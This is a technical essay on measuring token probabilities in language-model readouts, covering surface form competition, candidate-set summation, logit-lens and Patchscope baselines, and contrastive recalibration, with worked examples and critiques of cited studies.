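*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described the problem in multiple-choice tests. In one question, a human wants to submerge himself in water and must choose between a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A language model spreads probability over every possible string, so some goes to "Bathtub", a good answer that isn't an option, which leaves less for "Whirlpool bath". In another example, GPT-3 correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" higher when "USA" is rewritten as "U.S. of A."

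Their remedy is to divide each answer's probability by its probability after a neutral premise, usually just the end of the prompt:

score(y) = P(y | question) / P(y | neutral premise)

For "The bar closed because", the neutral premise is the word "because". A rare phrase has a low probability in both places, so its rarity largely cancels. The cancellation is exact under one condition. Suppose "whirlpool bath" always receives a fixed share s of the probability of its whole concept G, which includes "bathtub" and the rest:

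score(y) = s · P(G | question) / (s · P(G | neutral premise)) = P(G | question) / P(G | neutral premise)

If the question also changes how likely the model is to use each wording of the concept, s differs between numerator and denominator, and the score no longer equals the ratio for the concept. Even when the score is exact, the highest-scoring concept is the one whose probability rose by the largest factor, which may not be the most probable one.

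Holtzman and colleagues compared scoring methods on 16 test sets with eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. Depending on the model, the remedy scored best or tied for best on 62.5% to 86.7% of the sets. With the largest GPT-3, it raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%. On the easier half of ARC, another science test, it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%, perhaps because many correct answers there are stock phrases that are likely in any context.

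These gains don't show that competition between wordings was the cause, so Holtzman and colleagues tried to remove the competition by swapping the two parts of cause-and-effect questions. The original order compares "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" as continuations of "The bar closed because". The swapped order compares how likely each answer makes the fixed continuation "the bar closed". In the original order, "it was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, so the first was 55 times as likely even though the two mean nearly the same. After the swap, the fixed continuation had a log-probability of about −12 with either time.

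They concluded that competition was the main reason raw probability had done badly. The accuracy figures support this less well than the single example does. Raw probability was more accurate on the swapped questions with four of the eight models, less accurate with three and equally accurate with one. With the largest GPT-3, its accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. The swapped sentences are less natural, which may have hidden a gain, so the test is inconclusive.

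Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found a way to limit how much competition can matter. For each answer choice, they define competition as the probability of all its synonyms together minus the probability of the listed wording. Nobody can usually compute this, because the full list of synonyms is rarely known. But the total over all choices can't exceed the probability that the model leaves outside the listed answers:

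total competition ≤ 1 − (sum of the probabilities of the listed answers)

If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, only 0.10 remains. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total for "puddle" would be 0.45, and the model would still choose "whirlpool bath".

This bound rarely helps in a hidden-layer readout. At layer 15 of the "bank" example, " shore" (0.006) and " finance" (0.020) differ by 0.014, while the rest of the vocabulary has a total probability of 0.974. Counting unlisted words could easily reverse the order, so the researcher has to list them.

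Wiegreffe and colleagues also tested whether accuracy improves when a model puts more probability on the answer choices. They varied the prompt for six models on three sets of questions. Printing the choices in the prompt as a lettered list, with one solved example, brought the choices' total probability close to 100% for every model. On the exam questions of the MMLU benchmark, prompts that produced a higher total tended to produce higher accuracy for FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, with rank correlations of 1.00 and 0.98. For OPT 30B and the GPT-3 model curie, the correlation was −0.84, so accuracy tended to fall as the total rose.

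A further comparison suggests why. Showing a model the choices without the question raised the choices' total probability from 0% to 67% on average and changed accuracy by about 6 percentage points. Adding the question then raised the total by only 3 points but accuracy by almost 12. The total depended mostly on whether the prompt listed the possible answers, and the question affected how the probability was divided among them. The same may be true of the "bank" example. If " shore" and " finance" rise together, the readout may have shifted towards English nouns in general, and only the split between the two words is evidence of which meaning of "bank" the model is using.

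In the same experiments, Holtzman and colleagues' remedy of dividing by the neutral probability always improved accuracy when the prompt left out the choices, but it generally lowered the accuracy of the strongest models. King and Flanigan (2023), in *Diverse Retrieval-Augmented In-Context Learning for Dialogue State Tracking*, extracted customers' requests from booking conversations. They raised the neutral probability to a power between 0 and 1 before dividing by it, which worked better than full division. They also rewrote each of the model's outputs in a standard form before computing its neutral probability, so that a misspelling did not get its own, very noisy baseline.

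### Writing a candidate set

Dividing corrects one wording at a time. A readout contains the probabilities of all single tokens, so the researcher can also add up the alternatives directly. She needs a candidate set for each reading of "bank":

1. Before looking at the readouts, write down words for the river meaning and words for the money meaning, with equal care for both.
2. Add spellings and inflections, with and without a leading space, and check which of them are single tokens in the model's vocabulary.
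3. Remove every token that fits both readings. " deposit" can refer to silt or to savings, and " current" can refer to water or to an account.
4. At each layer, add up the probabilities of the tokens in each set, counting each token once.

The sum is the probability that a single draw from the readout lands in the set. The conclusions it supports depend on which words the set includes. With only spellings of "shore", the sum measures one word. Adding " coast" and " riverside" makes it a measure of a concept, and deciding which words belong to that concept takes judgement.

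The fourth step requires probabilities. Researchers who store log-probabilities have to convert them back before adding, but very small probabilities can round to zero on a computer. The log-sum-exp formula avoids this by first subtracting the largest value, m:

log P(S) = m + log Σ_(i in S) exp(log p(i) − m)

Subtracting the largest log-probability from each one before exponentiating makes the largest term in the sum exactly 1. *JET* (2026) uses the same subtraction when it computes the softmax denominator from logits. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.0060, 0.0015 and 0.0005, the log-probabilities are −5.116, −6.502 and −7.601. Subtracting −5.116 and exponentiating gives 1, 0.25 and 0.083, which add up to 1.333. The logarithm of 1.333 is 0.288, and adding −5.116 back gives log P(S) = −4.828, so P(S) = 0.0080.

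Adding the logits gives a number with no such meaning. Adding a constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but it raises a sum of three logits by three times that constant. Averaging the logits is little better, because the average corresponds to the geometric mean of the probabilities, which one improbable variant can lower sharply. The three tokens above have a geometric mean of 0.00165. Including " SHORE", with a probability of 0.0000001, lowers the geometric mean to 0.00015, a drop of more than 90%, while the sum of the probabilities stays at 0.0080.

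For each layer, Lee and Yoshinaga averaged the logits of the variants of "True", "Yes", "Correct", "False", "No" and "Incorrect", and trained a small classifier on these averages to tell true statements from false ones. On Llama-3.1-8B it reached 90.7% accuracy, about the same as a classifier with access to a full hidden state. Averaging does no harm here, because the classifier learns its own weights. But they describe their curves as probability mass, and an average logit can fall while the total probability of the variants of "True" rises.

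### Sum first, then compare with the baseline

Suppose the set contains three spellings of "shore". At layer 15 of the invented example, their values are:

| Token | Probability at layer 15 | Baseline p0 | Ratio p/p0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| " shore" | 0.0060 | 0.0002 | 30 |
| " Shore" | 0.0015 | 0.00001 | 150 |
| "shore" | 0.0005 | 0.00019 | 2.6 |
| All three | 0.0080 | 0.0004 | 20 |

Summing the probabilities before dividing gives a ratio of 0.0080 / 0.0004 = 20, while averaging the three ratios gives about 61. Only the first number has a clear interpretation, which is how many times more probable some spelling of "shore" is in the readout than under the baseline.

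The ratio of the sums is itself an average of the three ratios, weighted by each token's share of the baseline:

Σ p(i) / Σ p0(i) = Σ w(i) · p(i)/p0(i), where w(i) = p0(i) / Σ p0

The weights here are 0.5, 0.025 and 0.475, so the weighted average is 0.5 × 30 + 0.025 × 150 + 0.475 × 2.6, or about 20. A plain average gives every spelling a weight of a third, so " Shore" supplies over 80% of the result even though it has only 2.5% of the baseline probability.

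The plain average is also sensitive to tiny changes in the baseline. If the baseline of " Shore" were 0.00002 instead of 0.00001, a difference too small to matter for the model's behaviour, the average ratio would drop from 61 to 36, while the ratio of the sums would drop only from 20 to 19.5.

Summing can also hide a shift, because a common word with a high baseline can lower the ratio for the whole set. Suppose the researcher adds " water" to the set, and its probability is 0.003 both at layer 15 and in the baseline. The ratio falls from 20 to 0.0110 / 0.0034, or about 3.2, although the readout hasn't changed. The difference from the baseline stays at 0.0076. The researcher may be tempted to drop " water" after seeing this result, so the set should be fixed beforehand. Publishing the separate values next to the sum lets readers see which token lowered the ratio.

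### Right answers minus wrong answers

With two rival sets, a researcher can subtract one sum from the other. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, did this for sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which a sensible model should complete with a number above 32. No single year is the right answer, so following one token would miss most of what the model does. They added up the probabilities of all two-digit endings above the start year and subtracted the sum for all the others:

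probability difference = Σ_(y > start) p(y) − Σ_(y ≤ start) p(y)

The measure ranges from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small averaged 0.817 on 10,000 sentences. Hanna and colleagues had to leave out start years such as 1700 because GPT-2 normally encodes them as one token, so "17" followed by "00" as separate tokens does not occur in ordinary text.

A model could score 1 without reading the start year by always answering 99. As a check, Hanna and colleagues computed the probability of the year just after the start year minus that of the year just before it. Always answering 99 scores zero on this measure for almost every start year. GPT-2 scored 0.06 on average, which is small but shows that its predictions change around the start year.

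The two sets also differ in size. For a start year ending in 32, 67 endings are right and 33 are wrong, so a model that spread its probability evenly over all hundred would score 0.34. The same model would score 0.94 for a start year ending in 02 and −0.98 for one ending in 98. These values nearly cancel when averaged over all start years, so the overall score of 0.817 needs no correction, but the score for a single start year needs its own baseline.

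### From token sets to languages

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) used token sets in the hidden layers to test whether a model trained mostly on English data passes through English when it works in other languages. They gave three Llama-2 models prompts such as a short list of French words with their Chinese translations, ending where the Chinese for "fleur" should come next. They applied the logit lens to the last token at every layer and compared the probability of the correct Chinese word with that of its English equivalent, "flower".

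Many words have no token of their own in Llama-2, and some can be encoded in several ways. They therefore defined the probability of a language as the sum over every token that could begin the word in that language:

P(language) = Σ p(t) over all starting tokens t of the correct word

The tokens that can begin the English word "flower" are "f", "fl" and "flow", and with a leading space " f", " fl", " flo", " flow" and " flower". The Chinese character for "flower" can begin with either the token for the whole character or the token for the first of its three bytes. They discarded words that begin with the same token in both languages, such as "photograph" and French "photographier", so that the two languages' sets of tokens would not overlap.

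On the translation task, neither language had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. English then rose sharply around the middle and declined, and Chinese became the more probable language in the last five layers. The two sums don't add up to 1, because most of the vocabulary belongs to neither set. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model's middle layers work with concepts that lie closer to English words than to words of other languages. They do not conclude that the model first translates into English.

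The English sum is only an upper limit on the probability of the right word, because it includes starting tokens such as " f", which begins "food" and "family" as well as "flower". The token sets also differ in size. In a flat readout over Llama-2's 32,000 tokens, eight English tokens would get a total probability of 0.00025 and two Chinese tokens 0.00006, a fourfold lead unrelated to the prompt. This difference is negligible beside the large mid-layer rise that Wendler and colleagues report, but it would matter when comparing ratios at early layers, where their readouts are almost flat. A baseline with the same two token sets would remove the effect of set size.

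### Words of several tokens

Many studies score a longer word by its first token alone. This takes little compute and works with any lens, but different words can begin with the same token, which *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) calls a first-token collision. The paper uses the probability of an answer's first token to measure how committed a reasoning model is to its final answer at earlier points in its reasoning. If the final answer is 49 and its first token is "4", a model that gives 42 a high probability will also get a high score. The paper excludes the affected points and reports that the frequency of collisions depends on the task.

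Even a unique first token can mislead. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways this happens. A model may begin with "I believe the answer is" and give its letter later. Or it may begin with "A" as an ordinary English article, which the scorer counts as answer A.

The alternative is to score the entire sequence. The researcher feeds the word to the model one token at a time, whatever the model would have chosen itself (teacher forcing), and adds the log-probabilities:

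log P(word) = Σ_j log p(token j | prompt, tokens 1 to j−1)

If " est" has a probability of 0.004 and "uary" follows it with a probability of 0.5, " estuary" has a probability of 0.002. The remaining 0.002 is shared by other words that start with " est", such as " established". The researcher adds the log probabilities of the tokens within a word, because all of them must occur, but adds the probabilities themselves across alternative words, because any one of them counts.

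One candidate can also be the beginning of another. If the set contains both " shore" and " shore" followed by "line", the probability of " shore" already includes that of the longer word, so adding both counts the longer word twice. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) avoids this problem for numbers that some models write digit by digit. It counts "2" as an answer only if the text ends there, so the probability of "2" does not include that of "20".

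Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, applies the same idea to ordinary words. The study measures how strongly a model tends towards a word before someone forbids it. Rana lists the word in its original form, in lower case, capitalized and in upper case, each with and without a leading space. For each distinct variant, Rana multiplies the probability of its token sequence by the probability that the next token does not begin with a letter or digit, which excludes "Parisian" when the word is "Paris". Rana then adds the results. The sum is a true probability because no two variants can both be the complete first word. For the layer-by-layer curves, however, Rana uses the logit lens and scores only the word's first token, so for words of several tokens the curves track a different quantity from the one that defines the study's main variable.

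Rana had little choice, because a lens turns one hidden state into one distribution and cannot give the probability of a second token given the first. A Patchscope can give that probability if the researcher appends the first token to the target prompt and keeps the hidden state in place. This requires one more run for each longer word, and it again risks letting later tokens attend to the original placeholder.

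*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* tested how well a word's direction in the Jacobian lens can be recovered from fragments of the word. It used 500 words that are single tokens in five models and split each in two ("air" and "port" for "airport"). The first fragment alone identified the right word in 29% to 58% of cases, and the mean of both fragments in 23% to 67%. A mean also can't distinguish "black hole" from "hole black".

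Its own method, Concept Lens, takes high-ranking tokens from an existing lens as possible first tokens and has the model complete them into phrases. It then places each phrase in a fixed carrier text, derives a vector for the phrase from the model's hidden states, and compares that vector with the hidden state under study. In the test with split words, vectors derived this way identified the right word in at least 98% of cases. On 2,400 prompts with a hidden intermediate concept, the concept ranked in the top ten in 36.6% or 54.5% of cases, depending on the underlying lens. When the experimenters added the right phrase to the candidate list by hand, the rate rose to between 80% and 99%, depending on the model and lens. Most of the failures therefore came from an incomplete candidate list, a weakness that hand-written lists share.

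### Summing over two output positions

A word can also appear one position later than expected. Each earlier pair in the token-identity prompt is written as a token, an arrow and the same token again. After an inserted hidden state, the model may output the word immediately, or it may output an arrow first. If it mostly outputs the word first for hidden states from one layer and the arrow first for those from another, measuring the word's probability at a single position will show a rise or fall that reflects only the timing.

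The researcher can guard against this by adding the candidate set's probability at two successive output positions:

S = P_1(set) + P_2(set)

Suppose that for a second river sentence, the set's probability at the first position is 0.030 when the hidden state comes from layer 15 and 0.006 when it comes from layer 25, while its probability at the second position rises from 0.004 to 0.030. The probability at the first position falls to a fifth of its earlier value, but the sum over both positions barely changes, from 0.034 to 0.036.

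S is not a probability, because its two terms come from different distributions. With 0.9 at the first position and 0.8 at the second it would be 1.7, and formulas that contain 1 − p, such as log-odds, would break down. Halving the sum keeps it below 1 and leaves ratios unchanged. If the researcher wants a true probability, she can instead compute the chance that the model names the word immediately or directly after an arrow:

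P_1(set) + P_1(arrow) · P_2(set | arrow)

These two events exclude each other, so the result can't exceed 1.

The baseline has to cover the same two positions. Suppose the unpatched target prompt gives the set a probability of 0.0004 at the first position and 0.0016 at the second, where the arrow has already made a word more likely. The layer-15 ratio is then 0.034 / 0.0020 = 17. Dividing the two-position sum by the first baseline alone would give 85, five times as much, because it would leave out the second position's 0.0016. The token between the two positions must also match. If the patched run continues with an arrow and the baseline run with a comma, part of the difference between their second distributions comes from the different preceding text, not the inserted hidden state. The simplest solution is to supply the same arrow in both runs.

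## Choosing the baseline distribution

In the "bank" example so far, p0 has come from the target prompt with nothing inserted. The researcher could also leave out the information under study by typing the real word "bank" into the target prompt, averaging the readouts of many unrelated hidden states, using the hidden state from one layer earlier, or running the same sentence through an earlier version of the model. Each baseline removes something different, and the choice can change the layer where the river meaning seems strongest.

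### What each baseline removes

| Baseline | How to obtain it | What it removes | Same for every source layer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched target prompt | Run the target prompt with nothing inserted | The target prompt's own preferences | Yes |
| Real word | Replace the placeholder with the word itself and insert nothing | Also what the model expects of that word in general | Yes |
| Layer average | Read many unrelated hidden states from the same layer and average the results | Whatever the tool returns for any hidden state from that layer | No |
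| Previous layer | Read the same token one layer earlier | Everything that was already readable there | No |
| Original model | Run the same text through the model before fine-tuning | Everything the two models share | No |

The unpatched prompt is useful when the model writes a whole phrase about a hidden state. *SelfIE* (2024) describes a method that, like Patchscopes, inserts a hidden state into a second prompt and lets the model explain it in words. If the output is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the hidden state may have contained all of this or only the mountain, since the rest follows easily once "Mount Everest" is on the page. The method therefore gives each word a relevancy score:

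relevancy = P(word | hidden state inserted) − P(word | nothing inserted)

Both runs contain the same preceding words, so a word that the text alone makes likely scores close to zero.

*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) uses the same baseline to measure how far an inserted hidden state pushes a model away from its original answer. The score is the answer's unpatched probability minus its patched probability, divided by the patched probability, so an answer that falls from 0.6 to 0.1 scores 5. It equals the inverse of the probability ratio, minus 1.

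The placeholder in an unpatched prompt still has its own hidden state, and in a token-identity prompt the model will tend to copy the placeholder. If the placeholder is "cat", the baseline gives extra probability to "cat" and perhaps to related words. Averaging the baseline over several placeholders reduces this effect.

If the baseline prompt uses the real word instead of the placeholder, the baseline also includes the word's usual associations. Suppose "bank" at the end of the token-identity prompt gives " shore" a probability of 0.0008 and " finance" 0.018. At layer 15, " shore" is then 7.5 times its baseline instead of 30, and " finance" is 1.1 times its baseline instead of 2. These smaller ratios measure only what the river sentence added to a word that already suggests both meanings.

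### Why a fixed baseline can't move a peak

Inserting nothing at layer 5 and inserting nothing at layer 25 are the same run. The unpatched baseline p0(t) is therefore one number for each token t, whatever layer the hidden state comes from. For two source layers k and ℓ, the probability ratios r = p/p0 satisfy:

r_ℓ(t) / r_k(t) = [p_ℓ(t) / p0(t)] / [p_k(t) / p0(t)] = p_ℓ(t) / p_k(t)

A fixed baseline cancels when we compare one token's probability across layers. If " shore" is five times as probable at layer 25 as at layer 15, its ratio to the baseline is also five times as large. Subtracting the baseline leaves the difference between layers unchanged, because (p_ℓ − p0) − (p_k − p0) = p_ℓ − p_k. More generally, any measure that rises with p while p0 stays fixed puts the layers in the same order as the raw probabilities, so the token peaks at the same layer.

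A fixed baseline can still change a comparison between two tokens, t and u:

r_ℓ(t) / r_ℓ(u) = [p_ℓ(t) / p_ℓ(u)] · [p0(u) / p0(t)]

The last factor is the same at every layer. For " shore" and " finance" it is 0.010 / 0.0002 = 50:

| Layer | " shore" / " finance", raw | Ratio for " shore" | Ratio for " finance" | " shore" / " finance", ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.033 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 15 | 0.3 | 30 | 2 | 15 |
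| 25 | 2 | 150 | 1.5 | 100 |

The raw probability of " shore" overtakes that of " finance" somewhere between layers 15 and 25, but " shore" is already ahead at layer 5 when each probability is divided by its value under p0. Dividing by p0 therefore changes when the river meaning overtakes the money meaning, but not where the river meaning is strongest, which is layer 25 either way. The real-word baseline has the same limitation, since it also comes from a run with nothing inserted.

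To correct the shape of a curve, she needs a baseline that varies with the layer. She can take hidden states from a few hundred sentences that have nothing to do with rivers, insert each one at the layer it came from, and average the probability of " shore" at each layer. Suppose the averages are 0.0004, 0.0006 and 0.010:

| Layer | p(" shore") | Ratio to unpatched prompt (0.0002) | Layer average | Ratio to layer average |
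|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0004 | 2 | 0.0004 | 1 |
| 15 | 0.006 | 30 | 0.0006 | 10 |
| 25 | 0.030 | 150 | 0.010 | 3 |

The increase in the probability of " shore" peaks at layer 25 against the unpatched baseline, but at layer 15 against a baseline from unrelated hidden states. Between layers 15 and 25, the probability rose fivefold with the river sentence's hidden states and almost seventeenfold with unrelated ones. At layer 5, the probability was double the unpatched baseline, but the river sentence had no effect when compared with unrelated hidden states.

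A layer average taken over hidden states from random words removes what the tool returns for any input at that layer. Using states of "bank" from sentences about money also removes the word's general associations, so this average is a layer-specific version of the real-word baseline. If many of the reference texts are travel articles, some will mention shores and make the average too high. Averaging the hidden states and then reading out the mean gives a different distribution from averaging the readouts, because softmax is not linear. The mean hidden state also may not resemble any state the model produces.

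### How far readouts lean towards certain words

Whether a layer average is worth the trouble depends on how strongly a tool favours some tokens regardless of the prompt. Belrose and colleagues measured this for the logit lens. They averaged each token's probability over all positions in a large sample of text, once for the readouts at layer ℓ, giving q_ℓ(v), and once for the model's final output, giving p(v). An unbiased lens would produce the same average for every token, even if its individual readouts were poor. They define the bias as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two averages:

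bias at layer ℓ = Σ_v p(v) · log2[p(v) / q_ℓ(v)]

The logit lens's bias for GPT-Neo-2.7B was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. A bias of 4 bits means that the lens's average probability for a token typically differs from the model's by a factor of 16, using a geometric mean weighted by how often the model predicts each token. For comparison, the final outputs of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by 0.0068 bits, a factor of about 1.005. The version of the logit lens in this test kept the model's last layer, which should have reduced its bias.

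Belrose and colleagues conclude that a logit-lens curve can't be interpreted as a series of beliefs that the model updates as evidence comes in. Nobody should be able to predict which way a rational agent's beliefs will move next, but with a biased lens, one can predict that the tokens it underrates will rise by the final layer. Some of the rise in a token's curve may therefore come from the bias shrinking in later layers.

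The bias of the logit lens disappears at the end of the network, so at least the last part of the curve needs a layer-specific correction. A fixed baseline would be enough if the bias favoured the same tokens by the same amount at every layer. The accuracy figures in *Darkness Visible* also suggest that the lens affects the shape of a curve. From the seventh layer of its 12-layer model to the last, the share of top tokens that were correct rose by 28 percentage points under the logit lens and by 20 under the tuned lens.

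The tuned lens had a much lower bias in the same test, but it still needs a baseline. Like the first check by Gupta and colleagues, the bias measure can't detect a lens that always returns the model's average output. Dividing by the layer average would expose such a lens, because every ratio would equal 1.

These measurements are for lenses. In Patchscopes, the bias depends on the target prompt as well as the layer, so researchers have to measure it with their own prompt.

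### The purple broccoli

Removing the target prompt's preferences leaves the word's own associations, which can hide the information the researcher wants to find. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models the source prompt "Here is a purple broccoli", saved the hidden state of "broccoli", and inserted it at the placeholder x in "The color of x is green or purple?". The models often answered "green".

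They took 1,146 object names and looked up the two colours that occurred most often with each in a large text collection. The source prompt always named the second most common colour. The score, called show rate, is the share of answers that give this colour, averaged over both orders of the two options.

Gong and colleagues then sorted the objects separately for each of four models. An object went into the "biased" group if the model chose the most common colour in both orders without any source sentence, and into the "non-biased" group otherwise. The biased group contained 166 to 516 objects, depending on the model. The show rate of ordinary Patchscopes was 11.84% to 28.47% lower in the biased group, with an average of 18.84%. They conclude that the model's bias overrides what the hidden state encodes.

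Part of this gap comes from how the objects were sorted. With nothing inserted, a model by definition never names the less common colour for the biased objects. For the others, it failed to choose the common colour in at least one of the two orders, so it gives the less common colour at least half the time, provided it names one of the options. The groups would differ even if the hidden states carried no information about colour. Still, the broccoli case shows that a Patchscope answer of "green" isn't evidence that the hidden state lacks "purple".

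### Subtracting the expectation

The proposed remedy is a contrast prompt, the target prompt with the real word in it: "The color of broccoli is green or purple?" Nothing is inserted, so the answer reflects only what the model expects of broccoli. Gong and colleagues combine the two sets of logits before the softmax:

recalibrated readout = softmax[(1 + a) · patched logits − a · contrastive logits]

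The strength a is at least 0, and a = 0 leaves the patched readout unchanged. The same formula appears in *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023), a paper on making models follow documents more closely. There, the first set of logits comes from the question with the document and the second from the question alone. In probabilities, the formula multiplies the patched readout by a power of the probability ratio and rescales the result so that it adds up to 1:

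recalibrated p(t) ∝ p(t) · [p(t) / p0(t)]^a

where p0 is the contrast prompt's readout. It therefore mixes a raw probability with a ratio to the baseline, and a sets the proportion.

Gong and colleagues prove what this does to the choice between two tokens. Let L be the logarithm of p(purple)/p(green) in the patched readout and L0 the same quantity for the contrast prompt. Both are logit differences, so the formula gives:

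recalibrated log-odds = (1 + a) · L − a · L0 = L + a · (L − L0)

If the inserted hidden state shifted the balance towards purple, L − L0 is positive, and a large enough value of a will make purple more probable than green. For example, if L0 = −3 and L = −1, green is still more probable in the patched readout. With a = 1, the result is −1 + 2 = 1, so purple is about 2.7 times as probable as green.

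For answers of several tokens, the contrast prompt also has to be extended. In the "shared" mode, both prompts receive the token chosen from the recalibrated readout. In the "divided" mode, the contrast prompt receives the token chosen from its own output, so the two texts diverge and the difference between their logits reflects the wording as well as the hidden state. Gong and colleagues found the shared mode more stable and recommend it.

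They tested the method at one layer per model on the biased objects, and on similar sets about gender, culture and age. In the zero-shot version, the prompt lists both options. In the few-shot version, it gives examples and leaves the answer open. The show rates for colour were:

| Model | Zero-shot: Patchscopes | Zero-shot: recalibrated (shared) | Few-shot: Patchscopes | Few-shot: recalibrated (shared) |
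|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 37.05% | 49.39% | 5.42% | 52.10% |
| Llama3.2-1b | 39.10% | 71.66% | 14.24% | 69.77% |
| Llama3-8b | 23.40% | 56.42% | 10.97% | 47.62% |
| Qwen3-4b | 48.20% | 73.45% | 18.41% | 68.90% |

The largest zero-shot gain was for Llama3-8b, whose show rate more than doubled, from 23.40% to 56.42%. The paper cites this gain as its best improvement and gives it as 33%, meaning 33 percentage points. The zero-shot gains match the peaks that Gong and colleagues report from varying a on the same colour data, which suggests that these gains are somewhat optimistic.

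Recalibration was not always the best method. On the few-shot gender task, Llama2-7b reached 82.08% when told to use only evidence from the input and exclude background knowledge. Recalibration reached 37.74% in shared mode and 40.57% in divided mode, slightly above the 34.91% of ordinary Patchscopes. The same instruction also beat recalibration with Llama3-8b, 34.15% to 29.27%. On other tasks, instructions often lowered the show rate, so they aren't a reliable substitute for recalibration.

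### Recovering information or just avoiding the obvious answer

In all of these tests, the correct answer was the less expected one, so a method could score well by avoiding the expected answer, whatever the hidden state contained.

The zero-shot scores need a benchmark for this reason. A model that always chose the first option would score exactly 50%, because each object appears with its colours in both orders. Llama2-7b's 49.39% is therefore no evidence that it recovered the colour from the hidden state, and Llama3-8b's 56.42% is weak evidence. Recalibration may have removed the preference for the usual colour without adding much preference for the correct one. Option order alone can't explain the scores above 70%, but a method that only steered away from "green" could also produce them. In the few-shot version, the model could name any colour, so random guessing would score far below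 50%. But the right answer was still the second most common colour for each object, which the model is likely to choose once the most common one becomes less probable.

A suitable control would be the source prompt "Here is a green broccoli". Gong and colleagues ran recalibration only on the biased subset with the less expected attribute, so their results don't show whether the method would still answer "green" when that is correct. Their formula suggests it might not. Suppose L0 = −3 as before, and the green sentence gives L = −2 because an inserted vector conveys "broccoli" a little less clearly than the word itself. The hidden state contains nothing about purple, but L − L0 is still 1. At a = 2 the two colours score equally, and at a = 4, the highest value Gong and colleagues tried, the result is −2 + 4 = 2 in favour of purple.

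*AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) ran this control on the same formula with documents instead of hidden states, testing Llama3-70B on two sets of questions with a = 1. In one set, the accompanying text contradicted what the model was likely to have learned. In the other, the experimenters had edited the text to agree with the model's own answer. The formula raised accuracy from 51.60% to 79.60% on the contradicting texts and lowered it from 88.20% to 64.00% on the agreeing ones. It also reordered the 20 most probable tokens by about the same amount in both sets, with rank correlations of 0.56 and 0.57 between the original and adjusted orders. The formula should have left the readout almost unchanged if the text had added nothing.

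Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, first checked what each model knew by asking every question in three phrasings without any text. They then built three sets of 400 cases. With Llama3-8B and a = 1, accuracy changed as follows:

| Model's own answer | Text | Ordinary output | With the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 59.50% | 21.75% |
| Right | Wrong | 4.50% | 0.75% |
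| Right | Right | 64.75% | 21.25% |

Accuracy fell even in the first row, the case the formula is meant for. Jiang and colleagues attribute much of the damage to answer length. When asked which country has the most pyramids, the model no longer stopped after "Sudan" but copied a whole sentence, and exact-match scoring counts that as wrong. This problem doesn't affect a readout of a single token, so the table overstates the risk for hidden-layer measurements. The results of Wang and colleagues are harder to explain by answer length, because the same formula and scoring raised accuracy on one set and lowered it on the other.

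Jiang and colleagues also describe the overshoot in log-odds. Values between L0 and L are weighted averages of the two readouts. Any positive a gives a value beyond L, and the overshoot grows without limit as a increases. If the text and the model's knowledge both favour the right answer, going beyond L can reverse that preference, which no weighted average can do.

Wang and colleagues reduce the damage by setting *a* separately at each step, according to how much the two distributions differ. This brought accuracy to 62.80% on the contradicting texts and 86.40% on the agreeing ones. The method is less suitable for comparing layers, because each layer would get its own *a*, and a change in the score could come from a change in *a*.

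For measuring what a hidden state contains, a comparison of two source sentences is more informative. Let L_purple and L_green be the patched log-odds after "Here is a purple broccoli" and "Here is a green broccoli". The difference between their recalibrated values is:

[(1 + a) · L_purple − a · L0] − [(1 + a) · L_green − a · L0] = (1 + a) · (L_purple − L_green)

The contrast prompt cancels out, and *a* only changes the scale. The difference L_purple − L_green contains the same information, doesn't require choosing *a*, and can't be positive merely because inserting a vector weakened the model's expectations. The equivalent in the "bank" example is to compare the hidden states of "bank" in a river sentence and a money sentence at the same layer. Because the comparison sentence gives a new baseline at every layer, it can also change the shape of the curve.

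### The previous layer as the baseline

A researcher who wants to know where a probability arises can subtract the readout of the previous layer. *IG-Lens* develops this idea for the logit lens. Let f(h) be the probability of the token under study when the lens reads hidden state h. The method selects some layers, always including the last, and draws a straight line from each selected hidden state to the next. It then adds up the effect of every small step along the line on f, a technique known as integrated gradients:

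credit for layer ℓ = ∫ ∇f(h) · dh, from the previous selected hidden state to h_ℓ

The gradient ∇f gives the rate at which f changes in each direction. Integrating a function's rate of change along a path gives its total change, so each integral equals the difference between its endpoints. When all credits are added, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

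[f(h_1) − f(h_0)] + [f(h_2) − f(h_1)] + … + [f(h_final) − f(h_last but one)] = f(h_final) − f(h_0)

The starting point h_0 is the mean hidden state over the positions in the text, so the credits add up exactly to the total change in probability, unlike raw logit-lens probabilities.

The proof also shows that the integral is unnecessary. By default, IG-Lens computes no gradients. It adds up the changes in f along the line, which gives the difference between two neighbouring logit-lens probabilities. The same arithmetic works for the "bank" numbers. Starting from 0.0002, " shore" gains 0.0002 by layer 5, another 0.0056 by layer 15 and 0.024 more by layer 25. These gains add up to 0.0298, the total rise from 0.0002 to 0.030. With Patchscopes, though, part of each gain may come from differences in how many layers process the inserted vector.

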